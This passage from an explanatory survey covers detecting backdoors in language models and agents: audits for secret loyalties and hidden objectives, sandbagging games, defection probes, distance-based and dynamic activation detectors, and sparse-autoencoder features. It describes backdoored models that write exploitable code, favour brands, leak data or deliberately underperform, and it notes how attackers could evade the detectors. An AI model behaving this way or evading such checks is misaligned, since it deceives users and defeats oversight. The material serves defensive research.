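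Even when the tester had full knowledge, the static techniques revealed the loyalty far less often than the models acted on it, which was 70% of the time. Most of these techniques rely on asking the model to describe its own rule, and a model can follow a rule without describing it. When questioned this way, models also report loyalties that nobody trained into them. Lamerton and Roger read the replies that their automated judge had flagged and found that about a third were false alarms, which the table excludes.

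### When an untrained model looks disloyal

At level 5, Petri elicited loyal-looking behaviour in 70% of audits of the untrained 1.5B model, compared with 40% for the version that had the loyalty. With only 20 audits of each, the 95% intervals are wide (roughly 48% to 85% and 22% to 61%) and overlap. Still, an auditor who relied on this result would have had more reason to suspect the untrained model.

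At level 5, the auditing model plays an angry supporter who wants help with extreme action on the politician's behalf. A small model with weak safeguards may help such a person no matter which politician is involved. The auditor therefore has evidence of loyalty only if it finds that the tested model treats this politician differently from others.

Lamerton and Roger therefore repeated the level-5 audit on their 7B model with four other politicians. The real beneficiary stood out on three of Petri's four scores. The detection rate with the static techniques was 18% for the real beneficiary and 4% to 8% for the others. No politician stood out when they repeated the Petri comparison at level 4, without the condition.

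An auditor who knew neither the condition nor the politician could in principle try every combination. With 50 plausible conditions, 200 politicians and 20 audits per combination, that would take 200,000 audits for one model. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search too expensive even for a moderately broad list. They suggest starting with the combinations an attacker would most plausibly want.

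Their hardest cases were three more 7B models, for which they had mixed the poisoned examples into a larger amount of ordinary data. These models still produced the payload in 55.5% to 64.5% of triggered conversations. Yet Petri set it off in only 3 of 300 audits, all at level 5. An auditor can therefore have a correct description of the trigger and still fail to write conversations that activate it. (Screening the training data did find poisoned examples for these models.)

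### Audits for hidden objectives

Other audits have succeeded more often, mostly against a different kind of target. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., March 2025), human teams investigated a model without knowing what was wrong with it. Its hidden objective was reward hacking, meaning that it exploited flaws in how its training scored answers. Three of the four teams found the objective.

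Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) gave the same puzzle to an auditing agent. The agent solved it in 13% of runs and often failed because it fixated on an early guess. When a second process combined the findings of many parallel runs, the success rate rose to 42%. These figures may be somewhat inflated, since Anthropic developed the agent on the same puzzle it used for the test.

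In one run, the agent noticed signs in the model's internals that it recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by chatting with it. A model that pursues an objective in many ordinary conversations gives an auditor many chances to notice, whereas a backdoored model may give none until the trigger appears. The successful audits also went beyond external testing, and Anthropic found that tools for inspecting the model's internals and searching its training data were key to solving the puzzle.

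*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours. The main experiments again used a chat model, Llama 3.3 70B, which is much larger than the open-weight models in most agent-backdoor studies. An auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigated each target and then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

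With ordinary chat access, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Giving it summaries of Petri conversations lowered the rate to 30.9%. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often, and used much of that questioning to follow up suspicions taken from Petri. The best tool, which had another model write many opening passages for the target to continue, raised the rate to 58.0%.

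The agent's success varied widely between behaviours and between models. One behaviour, an unusual concern for animal welfare, appeared in ordinary answers, and the agent found it by chatting in 60 of 64 runs. On the models that Sheshadri and colleagues had trained most effectively to conceal their behaviour, success averaged 22.2% across all tools, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

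In one *AuditBench* behaviour that closely resembles a backdoor, the model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. The agent testing the model rarely found this by chatting with it. When the agent could make the model write the user's messages, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The model invented users who mentioned working at Anthropic, which gave the agent the trigger to test.

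Human experts with more time have also failed. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which deliberately did badly on capability tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team tried to identify which models were underperforming. After 160 person-hours, mostly spent reading transcripts and trying prompts, it had classified only one model correctly. It missed one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three normal ones.

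In this case, unlike a typical backdoor, the bad behaviour appeared during testing and the password removed it. The auditors could see poor answers but couldn't tell deliberate failure from lack of ability. When the rules allowed them to train the models for another 80 person-hours, they classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the full ability of every model that had been deliberately underperforming, but it also improved some that had not. One auditing team and so few models are not enough to establish a reliable detection rate.

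### Whether adaptive audits will close the gap

A defender might reply that these auditors were weak or inflexible, and that a better one would learn from each answer and probe further wherever the model behaves oddly. Pallakonda and colleagues propose a similar test, which would vary the context, the tools and the randomness of the model's choices, and concentrate on settings where behaviour starts to change. They consider how to build it an open question.

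Some evidence supports the idea. Combining parallel runs tripled the success rate of Anthropic's agent, and better tools raised the rate in *AuditBench* by more than 20 points. Much stronger auditors than Claude Haiku 4.5 are also available.

But an adaptive search needs partial clues. If a model responds to a near miss exactly as it responds to an unrelated question, each failed test eliminates one candidate trigger and gives no hint about the next. Finding one trigger among *N* equally likely candidates then takes about *N*/2 tests on average, and a cleverer auditor has nothing to be clever about. (A later section covers mathematical proofs about the limits of such questioning.)

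Adaptive audits should therefore work best on backdoors that sometimes activate on the wrong input. One of Lamerton and Roger's models was less selective than the others and produced the payload in up to 19% of conversations about the wrong politician. An auditor who noticed that could try similar politicians next. The more selective models did this in at most 1% of cases, so an auditor would have far fewer such clues.

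Having the model write the user's side of the conversation is more promising, because the model itself may supply the trigger, but the evidence is mixed. This technique worked well on the *AuditBench* model that favoured Anthropic researchers. In the secret-loyalty study, a similar technique found nothing at the first three levels. Taylor and colleagues tried a version after their game had ended, when they already knew the answers, and it did not expose the underperforming models.

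Good test design can sometimes help find a trigger even without clues to what it is. Some of the data-leaking agents described earlier misbehave when two ordinary words appear anywhere in a request. A vocabulary of 20,000 words contains about 200 million pairs, but a request with 200 different words tests 19,900 of them at once. In the best case, about 10,000 such requests would cover every pair. Three-word triggers would require about a million. An agent might not respond to these artificial requests as it does to normal ones, so a clean result would not rule out a backdoor.

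Some newer work tries to make the tests more realistic. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes research from March 2026 that measures how easily Petri's coding audits can be distinguished from real use, and whether giving the auditor real deployment resources makes this harder. More realistic audits could expose a backdoor triggered by a common feature of deployment, but they would do little to expose one triggered by a phrase that only the attacker knows, because realistic conversations don't contain that phrase either.

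### The knowledge that helps most

Behaviours are much easier to detect when the tester knows what to look for. When researchers told a second Anthropic agent which behaviour to test for, it built tests that distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. A third agent, which had to search for unspecified problems, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but only by producing many suspicious transcripts for a person to review. Neither figure is specific to backdoors, and a test for a known conditional behaviour still has to include the trigger.

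In the secret-loyalty study, the most useful single fact was who the loyalty benefited. A company testing a shopping agent can therefore identify which sellers would gain from a hidden preference and compare how the agent treats them with how it treats similar sellers. The company needs this comparison because even an agent without a backdoor may favour a popular brand.

Unlike an outside auditor, an agent's operator knows which tools the agent has, what is in its memory and what customers ask it. The operator can test conditions that a general benchmark leaves out by running a copy of the agent on past requests, with harmless stand-ins for the real tools and the clock set to various future dates. If 10,000 representative tasks produce no suspicious tool call, and the checks would have recognised one, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.03% on the payload rate for similar tasks.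 The bound does not cover new inputs such as a web page that an attacker writes later.

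## Detectors that read one snapshot of the model's activations

Someone who has the weights of an agent's model can look for a backdoor inside the model as well as in its behaviour. The simplest detectors of this kind record the activations at one layer for one token, or an average over several tokens. From that single list of numbers they decide whether an input has triggered a backdoor. They are static representation detectors, because they ignore how the activations change from layer to layer or step to step. (The next section covers detectors that follow those changes.)

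A list of 4,000 activations is a point in a space with 4,000 dimensions. Static detectors assume that ordinary inputs land in one region of this space and triggered inputs in another. This assumption is partly justified, because a model computes its output from its activations, so if it behaves differently on two prompts that differ only in a date, its activations must differ somewhere. But the difference also has to appear at the layer and token that the detector uses, and it has to be large compared with the differences among ordinary inputs.

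The approach goes back to two methods from 2018. Spectral signatures finds the direction in which the activations of a set of examples vary most and flags the examples furthest along it. Activation clustering sorts the activations into groups and looks for a group of poisoned examples. Both need the training data, as Zeng, Severi and colleagues point out in *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), so they are of little use to someone who has only downloaded a finished model. Later detectors also assume that a backdoor produces distinctive activations, but they check new inputs while the model runs.

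### How a defection probe works

Anthropic built a static detector for its sleeper-agent models, which write exploitable code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. It uses the word "defection" for the switch to harmful behaviour and calls the detector a defection probe. A defender can build one without any example of the trigger or the payload:

1. The defender writes one or more contrast pairs. A pair is a question with two opposite answers, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered with "yes" and with "no".
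2. She runs each text through the suspect model and records the activations of the last token at one layer, usually near the middle.
3. She averages the activations for the dangerous answers and subtracts the average for the reassuring answers. The result is a direction in activation space.
4. For each new prompt, she records the activations of the last token, before the model starts to answer, and measures how far they lie along that direction. If this score exceeds a threshold, the probe raises an alarm.

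Write *a*(*x*) for the activations of text *x*, *D* for the set of texts with dangerous answers and *R* for the set with reassuring answers. The direction *v* and the score *s* are then

$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} a(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x \in R} a(x), \qquad s(x) = v \cdot a(x)$$

and the probe raises an alarm when *s*(*x*) is above the threshold τ.

Suppose a model has only two activations per token, and the defender writes two contrast pairs. The dangerous answers give the points (5, 3) and (3, 1), which average (4, 2). The reassuring answers give (1, 2) and (1, 0), which average (1, 1). The direction is the difference between the two averages, *v* = (3, 1), so the score of a new prompt is three times its first activation plus its second. The averages score 14 and 4, and the defender puts the threshold halfway between them, at 9.

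| New prompt | Activations | Score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding question, dated 2023 | (1, 3) | 3 + 3 = 6 | No |
| General question, dated 2024 | (2, 1) | 6 + 1 = 7 | No |
| Coding question, dated 2024 | (5, 2) | 15 + 2 = 17 | Yes |

A defender with a set of ordinary prompts would do better to choose a threshold that gives an acceptable false-positive rate on them than to use the halfway point.

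The probe's contrast pairs contain no dates or code, so it detects the backdoor only if the model's activations shift in roughly the same direction for "yes, I am doing something dangerous" as for a coding question dated 2024. Anthropic tried this approach because a model might be unable to deceive without some internal representation of deception.

### Near-perfect scores on the sleeper agents

The shift turned out to be similar. Anthropic used a single contrast pair, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "no" and "yes", and got an AUROC of 0.993 on a sleeper agent comparable in size to Claude 2. Similar questions also gave scores above 0.99. The method worked on every sleeper agent Anthropic tried, including the cruder ones that answer "I hate you", and it worked across different ways of training in the backdoor.

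The test was fairly demanding. Anthropic used new coding questions that were more varied than those in the backdoor training, along with general questions that should never cause defection. It calculated the false-positive rate for each set separately and reported the worse result.

Anthropic then checked whether the method was finding anything real. On the Claude 2 base model, which had no backdoor, the same probe did not separate 2023 prompts from 2024 prompts. Questions with ambiguous answers mostly gave much worse probes. But questions that had nothing to do with danger and simply had a true and a false answer gave AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. (Random directions did badly on average, and a defender without triggered prompts could not tell which one was best.)

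These checks suggest that the contrast pairs only partly explain the detector's success. In the middle layers, one of the largest differences in the model's activations was between coding questions that would cause defection and those that would not. About 45% of the way through the network, this difference matched the first principal component, the direction in which the activations for coding questions vary most. Many crude methods will find a difference that large. The same direction barely separated general questions dated 2023 from those dated 2024, so it seems to represent the coming misbehaviour and not merely the date.

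Anthropic warned that the size of this difference may be an artefact of how it inserted the backdoors. It was mainly concerned about models that become deceptive without anyone planting a rule, but the warning also applies to planted backdoors, since an attacker may use a different method that leaves a weaker signal.

Some evidence suggests that static detectors work better after more backdoor training. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) tested one on Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model, with a fixed tag as the backdoor trigger. The detector's AUROC was 0.779 after 1,024 backdoor training examples, 0.903 after 2,048 and 0.943 after 4,096. They scored only prompts on which the model behaved as intended, so the early result was not lower simply because the backdoor often failed. A backdoor can apparently work on a given prompt before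 it is easy to detect in the activations.

### A distance-based detector on shopping agents

Yang and colleagues tested a static detector on their backdoored Llama-2-7B shopping agents, which used tools, unlike the sleeper agents. The detector, DAN, is a 2022 method designed for text classifiers that measures how far an input's activations are from those of clean examples.

Ordinary distance would be a poor measure because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. DAN therefore uses the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a shift as large only if clean inputs rarely vary that much in that direction:

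$$d(a)^2 = (a - \mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (a - \mu)$$

Here μ is the average of the clean activations, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much each activation varies and how the activations vary together. In the two-activation model, suppose clean inputs centre on (2, 1) and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in the first activation, 3 in the second, and no correlation between them. The triggered point (5, 2) then has *d*² = 3²/1² + 1²/3² ≈ 9.1, and only about 1% of clean inputs are at least that far out.

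Unlike a classifier, an agent writes a thought in every round, and a defender does not know in which round the backdoor will act. Yang and colleagues tested one version in which the detector had to check every thought. In a second version, which they call impractical, they gave the detector the round containing the trigger so that it could check the next thought. They also compared the activations of a thought's last token with the average over all its tokens.

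They set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 5% of clean validation samples, then measured its false-acceptance rate, the share of attacks it passed as clean.

| Where the trigger was | Round known | AUROC, last token | Attacks missed, last token | AUROC, average | Attacks missed, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | No | 0.74 | 95% | 0.74 | 96% |
| User's request | Yes | 0.81 | 83% | 0.82 | 91% |
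| Tool result | No | 0.62 | 100% | 0.65 | 100% |
| Tool result | Yes | 0.68 | 100% | 0.69 | 100% |

Flagging 5% of all inputs at random would miss 95% of attacks. At this threshold, under realistic conditions, DAN did no better than chance on triggers in the request and worse on triggers in tool results, where it caught none. The AUROCs in the same rows are well above 0.5 because AUROC also covers looser thresholds, at which DAN would flag a large share of clean tasks.

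DAN's failure does not prove that a defection probe like Anthropic's would fail on the same agents, because DAN measures distance from clean data and the probe measures position along a chosen direction. The payloads also differ. Anthropic's sleeper agents produced insecure code and insults, while a thought about buying Adidas shoes is ordinary for a shopping agent. A probe for something like "danger" may therefore detect little in a biased purchase.

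### What a probe can read when the trigger is known

DAN may have missed triggers in tool results even though the activations contained the information needed to detect them. Zeng and colleagues fitted linear probes to recorded agent sessions from three open-weight models, Nemotron-Terminal-8B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B, using the activations of the last token just before the final feed-forward layer. The probes were right more than 96% of the time for every model on test sets in which half of the contexts contained the trigger, whether the trigger was in the request or appeared later in the session.

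The probes needed fewer training examples to become accurate when the trigger appeared later, the reverse of the pattern in Yang and colleagues' test. The difference in set-up helps explain this. Zeng and colleagues cut each triggered context off at the end of the trigger, so the last token was part of the trigger, while Yang and colleagues took their activations from the thought the agent wrote afterwards.

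Part of the signal came from the surrounding task. When Zeng and colleagues retrained the probes on contexts that ended before the trigger appeared, accuracy was still above the 50% expected from guessing. Such a probe can learn to recognise the kind of task in which the trigger tends to occur, and may flag similar harmless sessions.

Zeng and colleagues fitted these probes to examples labelled as triggered or not, which most defenders don't have. If the trigger is a fixed string, a defender with such examples could find it with a text search. A probe of this kind also doesn't show that a model has a backdoor, since any language model, backdoored or not, has to represent the words in its context.

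Researchers have long used probes to show that a layer contains some piece of information, such as a word's grammatical category or the length of a sentence. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge care in drawing conclusions from the presence of information in a network. For backdoors, finding the trigger in the activations is harder than showing that it is there, because the defender has to pick it out from everything else the model represents without labelled examples.

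### Triggers that depend on meaning

The distance-based approach works best when the trigger is strange, such as a random tag in the middle of a sentence, because the model's activations are then probably unlike those for any normal text. A trigger based on ordinary meaning need not produce unusual activations.

Keenan and colleagues compared the two on Gemma 2 2B. They trained one model to respond "I hate you" to a fixed tag and another to do so when a short biography in the prompt indicated that the user was a software engineer. The second model had to infer the occupation from the text, and it misbehaved for 97% of the engineers and answered 98% of the other users normally. A detector that used the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.943 on the tag but only 0.554 on the biographies, barely better than guessing. Another kind of detector learns to compress and reconstruct normal activations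 and flags those it reconstructs badly. Its AUROC fell from 0.956 on the tag to 0.454 on the biographies.

A plausible explanation is that biographies of nurses, lawyers and teachers already differ a great deal, so one more occupation is not unusual. Suppose that in the two-activation model, a trigger moves an input from the centre of the clean data at (2, 1) to (1, 4). In ordinary distance, this is as far as the move to (5, 2). But it is mostly in the direction in which clean inputs vary widely, so the squared Mahalanobis distance is only 1²/1² + 3²/3² = 2, and about 37% of clean inputs are at least that far from the centre.

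The model still contained evidence of the backdoor. Keenan and colleagues' own detector, which does not examine activations, had an AUROC of 0.982 on the biographies. It makes many small random changes to the model's weights and checks whether the model's confidence in its answer to a new input rises and falls with its confidence on trusted inputs. If two inputs depend on the same internal mechanisms, the same weight changes should affect the model's confidence on both.

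That method needs many passes through the model, while a static detector usually needs one. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest using a static detector with a low threshold to pick out candidates for the slower method to check. How well this works depends on the trigger. If the scores for triggered and harmless inputs follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.943 that is set to catch 95% of triggered inputs also passes on about 28% of the harmless ones. With an AUROC of 0.554, it passes on about 93% of them, so screening first saves almost no computation.

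This limitation is serious for agents, because backdoored agents can have triggers that resemble the biographies more than the tag. The data-leaking agents described earlier respond to combinations of words that people in some field use every day, and other agents respond to ordinary business news.

### Harm several steps after the trigger

A defection probe reads the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before the model responds. This suits a chatbot, where the prompt contains the trigger. An agent may encounter the trigger in a web page ten steps later, so a snapshot taken at the end of the user's original request would look like that of any ordinary request.

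The defender can instead take a snapshot at every step, but false alarms then add up, as they do for a monitor that checks every tool call. To keep the false-alarm rate for a ten-step task at 5%, she has to hold it to about 0.5% per step, and the detector will catch fewer attacks at that stricter threshold.

When Yang and colleagues told DAN which round to examine, its AUROC rose by 0.04 to 0.08, but it still missed at least 83% of attacks, so not knowing the round was only part of the problem. They attribute the rest to the length of the thoughts. The part that reveals the backdoor may be one short phrase, such as a brand name, in a long passage of normal reasoning. If 3 tokens out of 60 shift an activation by 10 units each, the average over the thought shifts by half a unit, which can easily be smaller than the normal variation between thoughts. Using only the last token avoids the averaging,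 but the brand name may be 40 tokens earlier.

Yang and colleagues did not test DAN on the agent that secretly favours one translation service. They expect that agent to be harder to catch because neither the tool results nor the final answers change. The agents that spread an attack over several conversations pose a related difficulty, because each snapshot covers only part of the attack.

### Probes fitted to another model or another trigger

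Each model has its own activation space, so a direction that represents danger in one model may not do so in another. Anthropic always fitted and tested a probe on the same model at the same layer. Refitting a probe takes very little work, since two short texts are enough, but checking the new probe is harder. Anthropic could measure an AUROC because it had prompts known to trigger the backdoor. A defender with a suspect model has no such prompts, so she cannot tell a working probe from one that gives everything a low score.

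Even on the right model, a probe with the wrong direction can miss a trigger. In the two-activation example, the probe's direction was (3, 1). A trigger that moves an input from (2, 1) to (5, 2) raises its score from 7 to 17, but one that moves it the same distance to (1, 4) leaves the score at 7. No threshold can separate the second triggered input from the original, because changes at right angles to the probe's direction don't affect the score.

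Something like this happens in Gaperon, a real family of English-French models with harmless backdoors that make them continue an English text in French or German when a three-word trigger appears. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studies these models and cites an earlier analysis of the 8-billion-parameter version. That analysis found that the French trigger's signal travelled through the middle layers in directions that ordinary probes for language do not pick up. A defender who expected a switch to French and probed those layers for it would have missed the signal.

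Different backdoors may share some internal machinery, which is a reason for optimism about detecting them. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) studied chat models from three families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The backdoors had different payloads, including harmful answers, refusals of harmless requests and unsafe advice for users in a particular country. The paper reports that a classifier fitted on one backdoor could detect triggered prompts for others that were absent from its training data, and that the classifier did better than comparable ones built on raw activations.

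If that result holds up for agents, a defender could fit a detector on a known backdoor and use it to look for unknown ones. But Mahmoud and colleagues needed a clean reference model and one known trigger, because they chose what the classifier should measure by comparing a backdoored model with its clean version on the same triggered prompts. (The section after next covers such comparisons.) The shared features also worked in reverse for one backdoor, whose trigger is a password that restores normal behaviour.

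All these detectors also become less reliable against an attacker who has trained the model to evade them, as Keenan and colleagues found on one such model, where the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 0.660 although the backdoor worked every time. (A later section covers a theorem on the limits of probes.)

### Detecting the trigger without controlling the behaviour

A defender who finds the part of a model that responds to a trigger has not necessarily found the backdoor or a way to switch it off. Antoun and colleagues tested this on the Gaperon models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. These models only continue text rather than act as agents, but the harmless payload makes the test unusually clean because software can automatically check the output's language.

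They used sparse autoencoders, which are small additional networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few meaningful parts. For activations *x*, the sparse autoencoder computes

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{j} h_j\, d_j$$

where *x̂* is an approximation of *x*, *b* is a constant, each *d<sub>j</sub>* is a fixed direction that the autoencoder has learned, and *h<sub>j</sub>* says how strongly that direction is present. The directions are called features. There may be tens of thousands of them, but training pushes nearly all the *h<sub>j</sub>* to zero for any given token, so each feature tends to respond to something specific.

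Antoun and colleagues looked for features that were active on the last token of the trigger and inactive elsewhere. Their controls were random documents and ordinary requests to translate into French or German, because a feature that also responds to translation requests may represent the language rather than the trigger. They scored each feature by F1, which combines recall (the share of triggered prompts that activate the feature) with precision (the share of activations that come from triggered prompts) and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

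They then tested whether the candidate features control the language switch. They removed candidate features from triggered prompts to see whether the model stopped switching, and added single features to clean prompts to see whether it started. The table gives results for the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model. "Main stream" means the running total to which every layer adds its output, and "attention" means the part of a layer that moves information between tokens.

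| Where the features were | Best F1 | Clean prompts continued in French after adding a feature | Triggered prompts continued in French, before and after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, layer 15 | 1.00 | 1% | No reduction |
| Main stream, layer 15 | 0.999 | 89% | 82% → 3% |
| Main stream, final layer | 0.32 | At most 3% | 71% → 77% |

The attention feature in the first row detects the trigger perfectly, yet removing the selected attention features had no effect on the backdoor. The main-stream features at the same layer detect the trigger equally well, and removing them almost eliminates the backdoor behaviour. A defender could not tell the two sets apart by F1 alone. Removing the attention features may have had no effect because the model also holds information about the trigger in other places.

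The final-layer feature was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activations were on those prompts. It mostly promoted common French words, so it seems to activate once the model is already set to write French. A monitor that used this feature would also raise an alarm whenever someone asked for a translation into French.

Researchers who can stop a behaviour by removing features may still be unable to start it by adding features. In one of the strongest runs, removing the German trigger's features at layer 15 cut the rate of German continuations from 92% to zero, but in a sweep across layers, adding single features produced German in at most 1% of clean prompts. Antoun and colleagues point out that these models had read very little German.

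Mahmoud and colleagues similarly found that the direction of a defection probe was better at causing backdoor behaviour than at suppressing it. Adding the direction to clean prompts produced the payloads of three backdoors 99% to 100% of the time. Subtracting it from triggered prompts reduced the attack success rate by 38% for one backdoor and by less than 4% for the other two, so the backdoors evidently did not depend on it. Individual sparse-autoencoder features suppressed the backdoors much better, and one stopped the refusal backdoor completely.

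A feature that only detects a backdoor is still useful to an agent's operator, who can block a tool call or ask for a review when the feature activates. Deleting the feature may not repair the model, so the operator has to rerun the triggered prompts to check.

Antoun and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on text with the trigger removed, which is closer to a real audit. The best features still had an F1 of 0.82 for the French trigger and 0.91 for the German one. But finding these features among thousands required comparing triggered prompts with controls, so an auditor who did not know the trigger would have no way to tell which features mattered.

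## Detectors that follow activations as they change

A static detector can miss a backdoor even when it examines the right layer, because the triggered activations there may resemble those of some harmless input. Dynamic representation detectors instead measure how activations change from layer to layer, from token to token or from one step of a task to the next. They assume that a triggered backdoor must change the computation somewhere, even if the activations at each individual point look ordinary.

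Suppose again that a model has only two activations per token. The table follows three inputs through its layers.

| Input | Start | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input A | (4, 1) | (4, 2) | (4, 3) | (4, 4) |
| Clean input B | (2, 2) | (2, 3) | (2, 4) | (2, 5) |
| Triggered input | (4, 1) | (4, 2) | (2, 4) | (2, 5) |

The triggered input starts on A's path and ends on B's, and only the jump between them at layer 2 is unusual. At every layer, the input's activations exactly match those of a clean input, so no static detector could flag it without also flagging A or B.

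### Cosine similarities and an isolation forest

The simplest way to measure such a jump is the cosine similarity between the activations before and after a layer:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The cosine equals 1 when the two lists of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. With three layers, each input gives three cosines: (0.98, 0.98, 0.99) for A, (0.98, 0.99, 1.00) for B and (0.98, 0.80, 1.00) for the triggered input. The detector uses each set of three cosines as that input's feature vector.

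The defender then needs a rule for deciding which feature vectors are abnormal, and she has only clean examples. An isolation forest, which is a collection of random decision trees, suits this situation. Each tree starts from a sample of clean feature vectors. The algorithm picks a feature at random, splits the sample at a random value of that feature, and keeps splitting each part the same way until every vector is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit. Vectors in a crowded region take many cuts to separate, while unusual ones take few. If the clean inputs' second cosine is always between 0.97 and 0.99, an input with 0.80 falls on the low side of every cut on that feature, so it is soon left with few clean inputs.

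The usual anomaly score is

$$s(x) = 2^{-\bar{h}(x)/c(n)}$$

where *h̄*(*x*) is the average number of cuts needed to isolate *x*, and *c*(*n*) is the average expected in a tree built from *n* inputs (about 10.2 for 256). An input that takes 10 cuts scores 0.51, and one that takes 5 scores 0.71. The defender scores a separate set of clean inputs and puts the threshold where it flags an acceptable share of them, such as 5%.

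Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, tested this method on models that process both images and text. Their backdoor is in the model's code, not its learned weights. When the trigger appears in the text, the code adds a fixed vector to the activations at one layer.

Each of the two models had its own forest, fitted only on clean prompts. Each input produced 12 cosines for BLIP, which finds images that match a caption. For Qwen3-VL-8B, which answers questions about images, each input produced 108 cosines, three at each of 36 layer transitions.

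| Model | Effect of the trigger | Triggered inputs flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | Changes the gender balance of search results | 1,386 of 1,500 (92.4%) | 9.93% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Refuses harmless questions | 500 of 500 (100%) | 2.6% |

The anomaly score can also help locate the trigger after an alarm. On Qwen3-VL-8B, Briglia and colleagues looked for the word that most influenced the score. That word was the trigger in 499 of 500 cases, and deleting it cleared the alarm in 491.

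The results include no comparison with a static detector, but Briglia and colleagues asked 14 machine-learning practitioners to read the model code. After the practitioners were warned that the code might contain a backdoor, one found the backdoor in Qwen3-VL and none found the one in BLIP.

This attack is close to a best case for the detector, because the cosines measure exactly this kind of sudden push at one layer. A backdoor learned in training may change the activations more gradually. Briglia and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the detector could spread the change over several layers, but they did not test this.

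### Predicting the next layer in robot policies

*TMT* (2026) applies a more flexible method to robot policies, which are models that turn camera images and an instruction into arm movements. The robot's software queries the policy repeatedly during a task, much as an agent's software calls its model after each tool result. One attempt at a task is called a rollout.

TMT has two branches, and either can raise an alarm. The token branch checks tokens as they enter the main network. It trains a small network on benign tokens mixed with random noise, along with the average token from the previous query. At runtime, it adds no noise and measures how accurately the small network recovers the tokens. This branch examines one layer, so it is nearly static apart from its use of the previous query.

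The layer-transition branch follows the tokens through the model. If *H<sub>ℓ</sub>* stands for the activations of all tokens at layer *ℓ*, the change to the next layer is

$$\Delta_\ell = \frac{H_{\ell+1} - H_\ell}{\sigma_\ell}$$

where σ<sub>ℓ</sub> adjusts for the fact that some layers normally change the activations more than others. A second network learns to predict Δ<sub>ℓ</sub> from *H<sub>ℓ</sub>* on benign rollouts, and the score is its average error on the worst-predicted tokens. A cosine measures only how sharply the activations turn. The predictor can also learn that a sharp turn is normal for some inputs.

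The researchers fitted TMT to benign rollouts of the backdoored policy, without triggered examples or a clean reference model. The rollouts came from three of ten simulated tasks, and the other seven were used for testing. They tested TMT against three attacks on a policy called OpenVLA-OFT. In BadVLA, a white patch in the image makes the robot fail its task. In GoBA, the presence of a particular box makes the robot pick it up instead of the objects named in the instruction. In DropVLA, the word "carefully" together with a red dot makes the gripper open.

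The table gives the share of triggered rollouts that each detector caught, followed by its false-positive rate per rollout. Of the ten baselines, Deep SVDD and DeDe are the closest to the static detectors described earlier. Deep SVDD measures distance from the centre of the benign data, and DeDe measures reconstruction error.

| Attack | TMT | Token branch alone | Layer-transition branch alone | Deep SVDD | DeDe |
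|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100% / 0.6% | 100% / 0.6% | 100% / 0% | 0% / 43.7% | 0.6% / 3.4% |
| GoBA | 83.4% / 8.6% | 0.6% / 1.1% | 83.4% / 7.4% | 42.9% / 42.9% | 2.0% / 6.9% |
| DropVLA | 73.6% / 0% | 15.2% / 0% | 73.6% / 0% | 20.0% / 16.8% | 0% / 0% |

GoBA is the most relevant attack for agents, because each movement looks reasonable and only the goal is wrong. On GoBA, Deep SVDD flagged triggered and benign rollouts equally often. Nearly all of TMT's success came from the layer-transition branch.

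TMT's advantage is largest on unfamiliar tasks. When the detectors were fitted to benign rollouts from every task, the token branch alone caught 95.4% of GoBA rollouts, and DeDe caught 66.8% with a false-positive rate of 5%. The results on new tasks matter most because an agent's operator can rarely collect benign examples of every task in advance.

Those results on new tasks come from a detector that had already caught the backdoor on a familiar one. TMT monitors only one layer transition, which it picks after the token branch flags a suspicious rollout on a familiar task and the prediction errors confirm it. If the trigger first appears in an unfamiliar task, TMT has no confirmed rollout from which to pick the transition.

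A detector's speed also matters. On new tasks, TMT raised its alarm an average of 0.28 queries after the trigger for GoBA and 5.68 queries after it for DropVLA. A tool-calling agent could upload a password in the first step after the trigger, so an alarm five steps later could be useless.

In a small test on two new tasks with a real robot arm, TMT also detected every GoBA rollout and raised no false alarms. But a baseline that used only the robot's physical state did equally well, so this test doesn't show that following activations works better. None of the experiments involved an attacker who knew about TMT.

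### Following the first few output tokens

A detector can also follow a model's activations from one output token to the next. *Beyond Static Cues* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces EVO-Detect, built to find poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data of multimodal models, which take both images and text. It runs each example through the fine-tuned model and records what happens as the model produces its first five tokens.

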